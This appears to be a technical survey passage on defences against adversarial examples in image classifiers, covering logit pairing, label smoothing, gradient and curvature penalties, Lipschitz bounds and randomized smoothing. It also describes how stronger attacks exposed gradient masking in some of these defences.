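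Adversarial pairing also rewards small logits, because halving every logit cuts the pairing penalty to a quarter without changing any prediction. Summers and Dinneen (2019) made this argument in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* and measured the effect on CIFAR-10, where pairing reduced the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02.

### The ratio of logit gap to gradient gap

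Whether smaller logits help depends on what happens to the gradients. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, derived a simple condition for this by treating the logits as linear near the image. A change δ to the image then changes the logit of class k by δ · ∇zₖ. The attack turns the correct class y into class k if

z_y + δ · ∇z_y < zₖ + δ · ∇zₖ

which rearranges to

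z_y − zₖ < −δ · (∇z_y − ∇zₖ)

The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε and wants the right-hand side to be as large as possible. The best choice is to move every pixel by the full ε against the sign of the gradient difference:

δ = −ε · sign(∇z_y − ∇zₖ)

Each pixel then contributes ε times the absolute value of its entry in the gradient difference. Added up, these contributions come to ε times the l1 norm of that difference. The attack therefore succeeds when

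ε > (z_y − zₖ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zₖ‖₁

The numerator is the logit gap and the denominator is the gradient gap. The class k with the smallest ratio is the easiest to reach.

Suppose a network has a logit gap of 13.5 and a gradient gap of 450. An attacker needs ε = 0.03, just within the usual limit for small colour images. If label smoothing divides both gaps by three, to 4.5 and 150, the attacker still needs 0.03. Dividing both by any other number gives the same result, as with the rescaled linear classifier in the first section. The required change would double to 0.06 if the gradient gap fell to 75 while the logit gap stayed at 4.5. The gradient gap can shrink because the gradients become smaller or because they become more alike, since two large gradients can have a small difference if they point the same way. As with any bound on sensitivity, the gradient gap must also stay small throughout the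 region that the attacker may search.

For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the formula predicted 55% accuracy under a one-step attack, and the measured accuracy was about 56%. The prediction was much further off on MNIST, where the allowed changes are larger. The formula predicted 57% for an adversarially trained network that kept 95%.

Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training narrows both the logit gap and the gradient gap, but it narrows the gradient gap much more, so the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap rises. They hoped to raise the ratio with less computation by shrinking the logits, which would also shrink the gradients. Label smoothing alone failed to do this on MNIST. It shrank the gradient gap, but it shrank the logit gap by at least as much, and the ratio fell slightly.

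### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

Kannan and colleagues made the boldest claim for any of these methods, on ImageNet, where multi-step white-box attacks had reduced all earlier defences to about 1% accuracy. They first applied PGD adversarial training at this scale, which took 53 machines about six days and kept only 3.9% accuracy. Adversarial logit pairing raised this to 27.9%. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 16/255 to make the network output a particular wrong class. On another network, logit pairing kept 30.2% accuracy and label smoothing kept 1.6%.

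None of these attacks took more than ten steps, and no step exceeded 2/255. They could therefore move a pixel by at most 20/255, barely more than the distance from its original value to the limit. If the first steps went in the wrong direction, the remaining steps could do little to correct them.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Accuracy fell sharply when they raised the number of attack steps in the original evaluation code from 20 to 100. With up to 1,000 steps and the same perturbation limit of 16/255, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly under the targeted attack, which produced its chosen class 98.6% of the time. Accuracy was 0.1% under an untargeted attack, which counts any wrong class as a success.

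Plots of the loss around individual images showed one reason for the original result. The paired network's loss was sometimes lower and bumpier near the image than an ordinary network's. PGD needed more steps to get through this region, but with enough steps it reduced both networks' accuracy to near zero at a perturbation size of 16/255.

Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that the method differs from the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues in two ways. The released version pairs clean images with altered ones but also computes its classification loss on the clean images, so it doesn't train only on the worst case. It also trains on examples designed to push the classifier toward a particular wrong class. These are weaker than examples designed only to raise the loss as far as possible.

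The refutation is incomplete. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The 27.9% figure also came from a different network design from the one that Engstrom and colleagues attacked.

### Larger steps and ten thousand restarts

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, filled much of this gap. They trained their own models with all three penalties, with and without adversarial training, and varied PGD's settings instead of using the defaults. On MNIST, for example, they raised the step size from 2.55 to 50 brightness levels, with the total change to each pixel limited to 76.5, and the number of steps from 40 to 200. They also ran the attack from up to 10,000 random starting points per image and counted it as successful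 if any run fooled the model.

The table gives the accuracy that remained under attack. The perturbation limit for CIFAR-10 was 16/255, twice the usual one, and the strongest attack on that dataset used 100 starting points. In the "half" rows, adversarial examples made up half of each training batch.

| Training | MNIST, default PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
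|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing only | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, half | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Adversarial training, half, with pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Adversarial training, all | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
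| Adversarial training, all, with pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Clean pairing and squeezing gave almost no real protection. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that these penalties had distorted it into many local peaks. PGD climbs the nearest peak and stays there, even if the loss there is too low to change the prediction. A larger step can carry the attack past such a peak, and a new starting point may be closer to a higher one.

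On MNIST, about half of the drop came from taking more and larger steps, and the rest came from the restarts. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 runs reached a loss above 2.3. Above that value, the image is misclassified, because the correct class has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine must have a higher one. Even if a run from a random starting point has only a 0.1% chance of finding an adversarial example, 10,000 runs will almost certainly find one.

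SPSA, a gradient-free attack, estimates the gradient from the loss at many randomly shifted copies of the image. It did worse than well-tuned PGD against logit squeezing on MNIST, leaving 54.1% accuracy. SPSA has to climb the same uneven loss surface as PGD, so its failure is weak evidence that a model is robust.

Adversarial pairing did better than the two related methods that need less computation. It raised accuracy by 3.4 points over the best adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10, and by 1.7 points in one comparison on MNIST, but it slightly lowered accuracy on both when all the training images were adversarial. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy of a model released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%, while plain adversarial training kept 16.3%. Mosbach and colleagues were not sure whether the remaining gains were real or whether pairing had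 only made the loss harder for attacks to maximize.

### Heavy smoothing without adversarial examples

Shafahi and colleagues made the strongest case for the methods that need little computation. They used label smoothing and logit squeezing at much higher strengths than usual and added random noise to the training images, which proved essential. On MNIST, a 40-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to zero with either method alone and to about 14% or less with noise alone. Label smoothing with noise reached 83.6%, well below the 93.2% of adversarial training.

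They thought that, without noise, label smoothing and logit squeezing regularize the gradients only on images like those in the training set, and that adding noise extends the effect to adversarial images, which lie just outside that set. Their measurements support this. Label smoothing with noise made the gradients of different logits both smaller and more alike, and both changes can raise the ratio.

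On CIFAR-10, a squeezed network kept 52.3% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.8% for an adversarially trained one. It was also more accurate on clean images, at 90.5% against 87.3%. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked it harder, nine restarts lowered its accuracy to 49.9% and 1,000 steps lowered it to 40.9%. They acknowledged that it was less robust than an adversarially trained network under such attacks, but took the modest drop as a sign that its gradients still worked. Losing eleven points to extra steps alone suggests some masking, although the network kept far more accuracy than the squeezed networks Mosbach and colleagues tested. Those networks were smaller and faced perturbations up to twice as large, so the two results don't contradict each other.

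Label smoothing without noise failed against stronger attacks. Fu and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network with a smoothing strength of α = 0.9, which worked best against PGD, and compared it with an adversarially trained network under the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
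| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| The same, following the logit gap | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| 18 restarts, each with a different target | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| PGD that adjusts its own step size | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| 20 restarts from specially chosen points | 0.15% | 49.13% |

The most effective attack started its runs from points where the network's logits differed widely, so that the runs moved in different directions. It reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to almost zero but lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only about two percentage points.

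The weaker attacks had already given a warning sign, because FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled the smoothed network more often than 20 steps of PGD did. More steps normally help an attacker, but here PGD's smaller steps seem to have left it stuck. Following the logit gap instead of the cross-entropy loss had been enough to break defensive distillation, but it made almost no difference here, so the softmax was not the main problem.

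Summers and Dinneen saw the same pattern on a smaller network. With label smoothing alone, accuracy was 41.7% under ten steps of PGD, close to what adversarial training achieved, but fell to 7.2% under 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.2% after only 20 steps. They observed that smoothed networks give almost the same logits for every image, but could not explain why this makes adversarial examples harder to find.

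The evidence on transfer attacks is mixed. Fu and colleagues reported that a smoothed network could not withstand adversarial examples made on an ordinary network. Summers and Dinneen found that a smoothed network still classified 66.7% of such examples correctly, but their attack was not very strong, since a second ordinary network classified 26.8% of the same examples correctly.

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, looked for better ways to share out the probability that smoothing takes from the correct class. Their adversarial label smoothing gives all of it to the class with the lowest logit. They proved that every such scheme equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on a logit gap. In this case the penalty is

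α · (z_y − z_lowest)

Another variant gives the probability to the strongest rival class, which penalises the output margin. The smoothed networks did better than ordinary ones against FGSM, a multi-step version of FGSM, DeepFool, and the Carlini and Wagner attack. But according to a footnote, the Carlini and Wagner attack ran for too few iterations on two of the networks, and more iterations "would have broken the models".

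A small example in the same paper is more convincing because it doesn't depend on any attack. Goibert and Dohmatob considered a two-class linear classifier whose features differ in how reliably they indicate the class. Its accuracy under the worst allowed change has an exact formula, and multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't affect that accuracy. Adversarial label smoothing still gave better worst-case accuracy than the classifier that is best without an attacker, especially at low strengths. It did so by giving the more reliable features relatively more weight, which moves the boundary. So smoothing can produce real robustness, at least in a simple linear problem.

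### Smoothing added to adversarial training

Smoothing gives more consistent results when combined with adversarial training. Summers and Dinneen first tested how much of the benefit of adversarial logit pairing came from smaller logits. Adding logit squeezing to adversarial training achieved slightly more than half of pairing's improvement, but adding it to a model that already used pairing didn't help.

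They then built a combined method. It uses adversarial training, label smoothing at a strength of 0.1, training images blended from pairs of others, and a version of pairing with a separate penalty on the size of the logits. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.03:

| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
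| With adversarial logit pairing | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Combined method | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

Extra attack steps made no difference, unlike with label smoothing alone. But under SPSA, the combined method's lead over plain adversarial training fell from almost six points to 2.5, and Summers and Dinneen concluded that both pairing and their own method probably masked gradients to some extent. Pairing alone kept a lead of 0.7 points under SPSA, which is seven of the 1,000 images tested. The combined method also lost more than seven points of accuracy on clean images.

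*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) measures the effect of label smoothing alone. Without smoothing, its adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 52.31% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD with ten restarts. Smoothing at a strength of 0.3 raised this to 53.02%. Against a version of PGD that optimizes the logit gap, accuracy rose from 50.55% to 50.90% at a strength of 0.2 and fell to 50.44% at 0.4. The gain of 0.35 points amounts to 35 images in a test set of 10,000 and could easily come from chance differences between training runs. Still, moderate smoothing helped slightly under every attack in the comparison, including SPSA.

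The benefit of label smoothing also depends on which labels are smoothed. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes adversarial training with additional images that a classifier had labelled automatically. Smoothing those labels lowered robust accuracy, although it should have reduced the damage from the incorrect ones. The drop had no clear relation to the strength of the smoothing.

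### Class centres placed far apart

Instead of holding the logits together, a network can learn to keep the classes apart. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, worked with the features g(x), the list of numbers that a network computes just before its logits. They gave each class a fixed centre μ in this space and trained the network with the Max-Mahalanobis center loss:

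L = ½ · ‖g(x) − μ_y‖²

The loss pulls the features of every image towards the centre of its class. The finished network assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre. All centres have the same length, and their directions make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. Three centres form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. For ten classes and centres of length 10, the squared distance between any two is

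2 · 10² · (1 + 1/9) ≈ 222

so they lie about 14.9 apart. If the features of an image sit exactly on their centre, they must move by at least half of that, about 7.5, before the prediction changes.

Pang and colleagues argued that the softmax loss lets features scatter because it depends only on differences between logits. They expected dense clusters to make robust learning easier, since each image would have many neighbours of the same class. But 7.5 is a distance in feature space. The input change needed to cover that distance depends on how fast the features change with the input, and the loss has no term for that rate.

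On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the new loss kept 24.8% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary loss. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. Placing the centres in random directions still gave 18.4%, so the clustering contributed more than the even spacing.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined this loss as one of thirteen recent defences. When they treated the distances to the centres as logits, the largest was near 0 and the others near −200, about as expected from the squared distance of 222. A softmax on such values saturates, as it did with defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%, so saturation was only part of the problem.

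They then dropped the softmax and attacked the quantity that decides the prediction. For each wrong class i, PGD minimised

‖g(x) − μᵢ‖²

to bring the features as close as possible to that class's centre. Trying every wrong class in turn reduced accuracy to under 0.5% at a limit of 0.031. The classes were still far apart in feature space, but a small change to the image was enough to carry its features from one centre to another.

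Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the original evaluation had included no adaptive attack, but the paper by Pang and colleagues reports results for attacks on the distance to the centres. One version pushed the features away from the correct centre. The gradient of that distance loss with respect to the features is g(x) − μ_y, which is close to zero when training has worked well, so the attack starts with little gradient to follow. Another version pushed the features toward the centre of a single wrong class and left the classifier with 26.6% accuracy. Trying all nine wrong classes is a stronger attack, which may explain part of the difference.

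Pang and colleagues also combined their loss with adversarial training. They reported 53.5% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, compared with 47.8% for adversarial training with the ordinary loss. Tramèr and colleagues did not report an attack on that combination.

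## Penalties on the input gradient and guarantees of smoothness

Shafahi and colleagues showed that a network is hard to fool when the gap between its logits is large compared with the gap between their gradients. The logit penalties of 2018 to 2020 acted only on the logits, so they helped only if the gradient gap shrank more than the logit gap. An older approach adds the size of the input gradient to the training loss, so that training shrinks it directly. On ImageNet, the best networks trained this way come within about five percentage points of adversarial training under strong attacks. But a small gradient at an image guarantees nothing about nearby images. A guarantee requires the network's output to change slowly everywhere within the attacker's reach.

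### Double backpropagation and contractive networks

Drucker and Le Cun proposed the first such penalty in 1992, two decades before the term "adversarial example" existed, to help networks generalise. Training minimises

L(x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂²

where the second term is the squared length of the input gradient and λ sets its weight. They named the method double backpropagation because the computer makes one backward pass to find the input gradient and another to find how each weight affects its length. The original version used a squared-error loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used the cross-entropy loss instead.

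Gu and Rigazio (2014) were the first to aim a penalty of this kind at adversarial examples, with their deep contractive networks. They penalised the layers one at a time, which takes less computation than penalising the derivative of the whole network:

L(x, y) + Σⱼ λⱼ · ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖

Here hⱼ is the output of layer j, and h₀ is the input. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole network is the product of the layers' derivatives, so keeping each one small keeps the product small.

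Both penalties constrain the network only at the training images. The designers of defensive distillation considered this when they decided against gradient penalties in 2015.

Inflating a network's logits can also shrink a penalty on the loss gradient, but only on images that the network classifies correctly. In the first section, multiplying a linear classifier's weights by 100 left it with almost no loss gradient but made it no more robust. On a misclassified image, the loss gradient of that scaled-up classifier has a length of about 500, and its square adds 250,000 to the penalty. A few misclassified training images are therefore enough to give a network with inflated logits a large penalty.

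Ross and Doshi-Velez's measurements on MNIST agree with this. The probabilities of the classes that the network didn't predict vanished in distilled networks, but stayed small and clearly above zero in networks trained with double backpropagation.

### Transferred examples and human judges

Ross and Doshi-Velez compared four kinds of network on MNIST, photographs of house numbers, and images of letters in many typefaces. One had no defence, and the others used defensive distillation, adversarial training with FGSM, or the gradient penalty. They generated FGSM examples against each network and tested all four networks on them.

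When the changes were large, networks with the gradient penalty resisted transferred examples best. They did worse against examples built on themselves, which also fooled the other three kinds of network. Masking would have made direct attacks weaker than transferred ones, so these networks' gradients evidently still pointed towards real adversarial examples. Direct attacks were weaker than transferred ones against the distilled networks. On two of the three datasets, FGSM returned their images unchanged because the gradients had rounded to zero, while examples built on any other network fooled them.

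The accuracy tests used only single-step attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran attacks with many steps, but they thought accuracy was a poor measure for those because the altered digits often looked more like the target class than the original one. Instead, they asked 11 people to judge such images. If an attacker has to redraw a 0 until it looks like a 6, a person might make the same mistake as the network. But the study was a small pilot on simple images, and it didn't establish how well these networks withstand a strong attack within a fixed limit on changes to the image.

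### Flat at the data point, steep just beyond it

A one-dimensional example shows what a gradient penalty can miss. Suppose the input is a single number, and moving it to the right by a distance d changes the output margin according to one of two functions:

f(d) = 2 up to d = 0.01, and 2 − 400 · (d − 0.01) beyond that

g(d) = 2 − 40d

Both margins are 2 at the data point, and the prediction changes when the margin falls below zero. For f this happens at d = 0.015 and for g at d = 0.05. With a limit of 0.031, an attacker can fool the first classifier but not the second. The slopes at the data point suggest the reverse:

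| Quantity | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the data point | 0 | −40 |
| Squared slope at the data point | 0 | 1,600 |
| Squared change in slope between d = 0 and d = 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared change in slope between d = 0 and d = 0.02 | 160,000 | 0 |
| Largest departure from a straight line up to d = 0.031 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Distance to the boundary (input margin) | 0.015 | 0.05 |

A penalty on the squared slope would push training from g towards f, the less robust function. FGSM would then leave the input unchanged, and the defence would appear to work. An attacker in one dimension could try a few values of d, but an image has thousands of pixel values, and the steep directions may be few and hard to find by chance.

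An undefended network can have tiny input gradients on some images and still be vulnerable on them. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) ran ten steps of PGD against such a network on 10,000 ImageNet images. The attack failed on about 25 of them (0.25%). On those images, the absolute values of the input gradient summed to 0.03 on average, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%, so those 25 images had adversarial examples too. For an adversarially trained network of the same design, the average sum on images that withstood PGD was about 12, or 400 times the undefended network's.

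### Curvature

The third and fourth rows of the table suggest a remedy, which is to penalise changes in the gradient at some distance from the data point. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, arrived at this remedy by studying what adversarial training does to a network. They found that a few rounds of extra training on adversarial examples sharply reduced the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which its gradient changes as the input moves.

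They then worked out how curvature affects the input margin. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction changes, let ‖g‖ be the length of the input gradient, and let ν be the largest curvature in any direction. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the image, moving a distance r raises it by at most

‖g‖ · r + ½ · ν · r²

An attacker needs this to reach c. Solving for r gives the least distance that could be enough:

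r ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

If c = 1 and the gradient has length 1, the attacker must move at least 1 when there is no curvature, 0.5 when the curvature ν is 4, and 0.25 when ν is 24. Reducing the gradient to zero at ν = 24 would raise the minimum distance only to 0.29. With a zero gradient and ν = 200, it would be 0.1. Flattening the loss at the image therefore protects little if the loss curves upward steeply around it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also cautioned that small gradients can hinder an attack on a network that remains easy to fool.

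This is compatible with the 2014 argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, though the two claims seem to conflict. A linear score with large weights is easy to overturn, as they argued, and for a given gradient, curvature brings the boundary even closer.

Their penalty, CURE, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance away:

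L(x, y) + γ · ‖∇ₓL(x + hz, y) − ∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

The direction z is the sign of the input gradient, scaled to length 1, and h is the reach. They chose that direction because the loss tends to curve most along it. The reach matters because many networks use the ReLU function, which consists of two straight pieces. The loss of such a network can have almost no curvature at any single point and still bend sharply a little further on, as f does in the example.

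Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set h to 1.5. A step of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by 0.027. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 7 brightness levels, close to the usual attack limit of 8. However, the paper gives a range of 0 to 255, and on that scale the step would move each value by less than a thirtieth of one level.

On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 levels, the larger of two networks trained with CURE kept 41.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. The smaller network kept 36.3%, compared with 43.7%. Without a defence, both networks scored 0.0%. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the 41.4% only to 41.1%, whereas extra steps had reduced accuracy far more for logit squeezing and label smoothing. SPSA, which doesn't use gradients, left accuracy at 44.5%. These results are evidence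 against heavy gradient masking, although the tests included no attack with many restarts. CURE needs two backward passes per training step, compared with around ten for adversarial training against a strong attack.

### Local linearity

A penalty can also cover the whole region open to the attacker. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction anywhere within the limit ε:

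γ(ε, x) = max over allowed δ of | L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y) − δ · ∇ₓL(x, y) |

Training then minimises

L(x, y) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · | δ* · ∇ₓL(x, y) |

where δ* is the change at which the departure is largest. The last term keeps the slope small along that change. The two extra terms belong together, because for every allowed δ

| L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y) | ≤ | δ · ∇ₓL(x, y) | + γ(ε, x)

If both terms on the right are small for every allowed change, the loss can't rise much anywhere in the region. In the one-dimensional example, f has zero slope but a departure of 8.4.

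Training has to search for the maximum with a few steps of PGD and may miss it, as an attack may. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way with one PGD step kept only 1.6% accuracy under the strongest attack in the comparison, while one trained with two steps kept 44.5%.

### The Lipschitz bound

Gradient, curvature and linearity penalties all act on training images, and nothing obliges a network to be equally smooth around a new one. A Lipschitz constant is a limit that holds everywhere. A network has Lipschitz constant K if its list of logits z never moves further than K times the distance that the input moves:

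‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂

As in the first section, dividing the output margin M by the fastest rate at which it can change gives a lower bound on the input margin. Here that rate is √2 · K, because the difference between two logits changes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. If the list moves a distance s in that way, each of the two logits changes by s/√2 and their difference by √2 · s. The prediction is therefore unchanged as long as

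‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 · K)

*Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to find a valid Lipschitz constant K. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any input, and the whole network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. If three linear layers have constants of 2, 3 and 1.5, with ReLUs in between, which never stretch anything, then K is at most 9. An image with an output margin of 4.5 is then safe from every change of l2 length below 4.5 / (1.414 · 9) = 0.35, whatever method the attacker uses.

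The one-dimensional functions have a single score, so the bound needs no √2. For g it gives 2/40 = 0.05, which is the exact input margin. For f it gives 2/400 = 0.005, a third of the true distance. The bound uses the steepest slope anywhere, so a flat stretch around the data point does not increase it.

For deep networks, the product of the layers' constants can greatly overestimate the network's true constant. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, together they leave every input unchanged. Their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1, but the product is over a million. The guaranteed distance shrinks by the same factor.

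Designers can avoid this by building every layer so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The whole network's constant is then also at most 1, which rules out inflating the logits, so a wide output margin does mean a wide input margin. The restriction makes the network harder to train well, and Chen and colleagues note that training with Lipschitz guarantees often scales poorly. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same approach to curvature. If every layer has a constant of 1, the curvature of the whole network is at most the sum of the layers' curvature bounds. Because this limit holds everywhere, an inequality like the one behind CURE becomes a guarantee instead of an approximation.

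Chen and colleagues settled for an empirical measure of smoothness. They measured how much each layer stretches the data it actually receives, which they called the empirical Lipschitz constant, and reduced it by setting small internal values to zero. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network under AutoAttack from 70.69% to 71.70%. The method doesn't guarantee smoothness, because an attacker doesn't have to stay near the observed data, and because the cut-off makes the layer's output jump at the threshold, which no finite Lipschitz constant allows. The case for the method therefore rests on its accuracy under attack.

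### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee even when nobody can usefully bound the network's Lipschitz constant. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the form of this guarantee that most later work uses. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, and runs the network on every noisy copy. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the network predicts most often.

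Let p be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and suppose p is above one half. No change of l2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. R is the certified radius.

The formula comes from a network with a flat boundary at distance r from the image. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, so a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(r/σ). R is the value of r at which this probability equals p. Cohen and colleagues proved that the flat boundary is the worst case, so an attacker cannot overturn the vote of any network with the same p by making a change smaller than R.

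The result is closely related to the Lipschitz bound. The averaged quantity Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, however sharply the network's output varies, and the vote is tied when Φ⁻¹(p) reaches zero. Dividing the margin Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives σ · Φ⁻¹(p) again.

With σ = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.06 for p = 0.6, 0.32 for p = 0.9 and 0.58 for p = 0.99. The defender can't know p exactly, so they use a sample to estimate a cautious lower limit. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is above 0.993, which certifies a radius of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises by about half, to 0.95, but this takes a hundred times as much computation per image.

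The method has other drawbacks. The network has to classify noisy images, so it needs training on them. A larger σ extends the radius for a given p, but it also hides detail, which lowers both p and accuracy. If the vote is too close, the classifier abstains. The guarantee also fits l2 changes much better than l∞ ones. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes of l2 length up to 0.5. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values, so if an attacker may change all of them, that length allows each to change by only about a third of one brightness level. Tests of adversarially trained ImageNet networks commonly allow changes of 4 levels, but they don't prove that the networks are robust to them.

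Random resizing and padding also relied on random versions of the image, and failed once Athalye and colleagues averaged over them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude most randomised defences from *RobustBench*, a public ranking, for this reason, but they note that some, including randomized smoothing, come with provable guarantees. A certified radius holds even against an attacker who averages perfectly.

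### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

For years, gradient penalties seemed to work only on small datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reopened the question in 2024 with a simple version:

0.8 · L(x, y) + 1.2 · (ε/s) · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁

Here ε is 4/255, and s = 0.225 corrects for the scaling of the network's inputs. The l1 norm suits an l∞ attacker because ε times that norm is the most the attacker can raise a linear loss. The penalty thus estimates how much FGSM would raise the loss, and training computes it only on unaltered images.

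They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, with this loss and compared it with the same design trained adversarially with three PGD steps. The table shows ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

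Penalizing the input gradient achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and each training step took 63% as long. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, a smaller network had a robust accuracy of 39.6% with the penalty and 42.1% with adversarial training.

Several checks suggest that masking plays little part in the ImageNet result. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks fooled the network on only 0.02% more images. The penalised network was 63.6% accurate on adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained network, but 54% accurate under PGD run on it directly, as expected if its gradients are useful to an attacker.

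Earlier attempts probably failed because of the ReLU. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the input gradient of a ReLU network also changes in jumps, which makes it hard to reduce through training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this by replacing the ReLUs in a ResNet-50, an older design, with GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape. With the gradient penalty, robust accuracy was 6.8% for the ReLU version and 30.0% for the GeLU version. With adversarial training, switching to GeLU raised it only from 31.6% to 32.6%.

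The penalty acts only at the images, so a network could satisfy it the way f does, by staying flat there and becoming steep nearby. The trained network did this only to a small extent. Its average curvature at test images was about 0.8, which is almost the same as after adversarial training, while ordinary training gave roughly a million. Along the path of an attack, however, its gradient and curvature grew faster than those of the adversarially trained network. This may be why its disadvantage grew from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255.

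A re-test in July 2026 supports the main figure for l∞ changes but found much lower accuracy for l2 changes. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, attacked 30 published models with several methods that search for the smallest successful change. On 1,000 ImageNet images, a model that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had trained with the penalty kept 54.1% accuracy at 4/255, almost the same as under AutoAttack. For l2 changes of length 3, the model had kept 20.3% under AutoAttack, but the re-test lowered this to 15.5%, the largest such correction for any of the 30 models. An adversarially trained model of a different design had almost the same accuracy at 4/255, 54.0%, but kept 27.4% under the same l2 attacks. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks and caution that these don't reliably measure the robustness of defences that mask gradients. The 2024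 tests partly fill that gap for l∞ changes because they included an attack that uses only the model's outputs.

### Why adversarial training leaves useful gradients

Adversarial training has no explicit term for smoothness, but it produces smooth networks. Training lowers the loss at the points that PGD finds. To stay low throughout the region around the image, the loss can't rise steeply for long in any direction. It could still have a narrow spike, but PGD's many small steps tend to find spikes, and training then removes them. As a result, the loss rises gently and fairly steadily from the image towards the nearest boundary.

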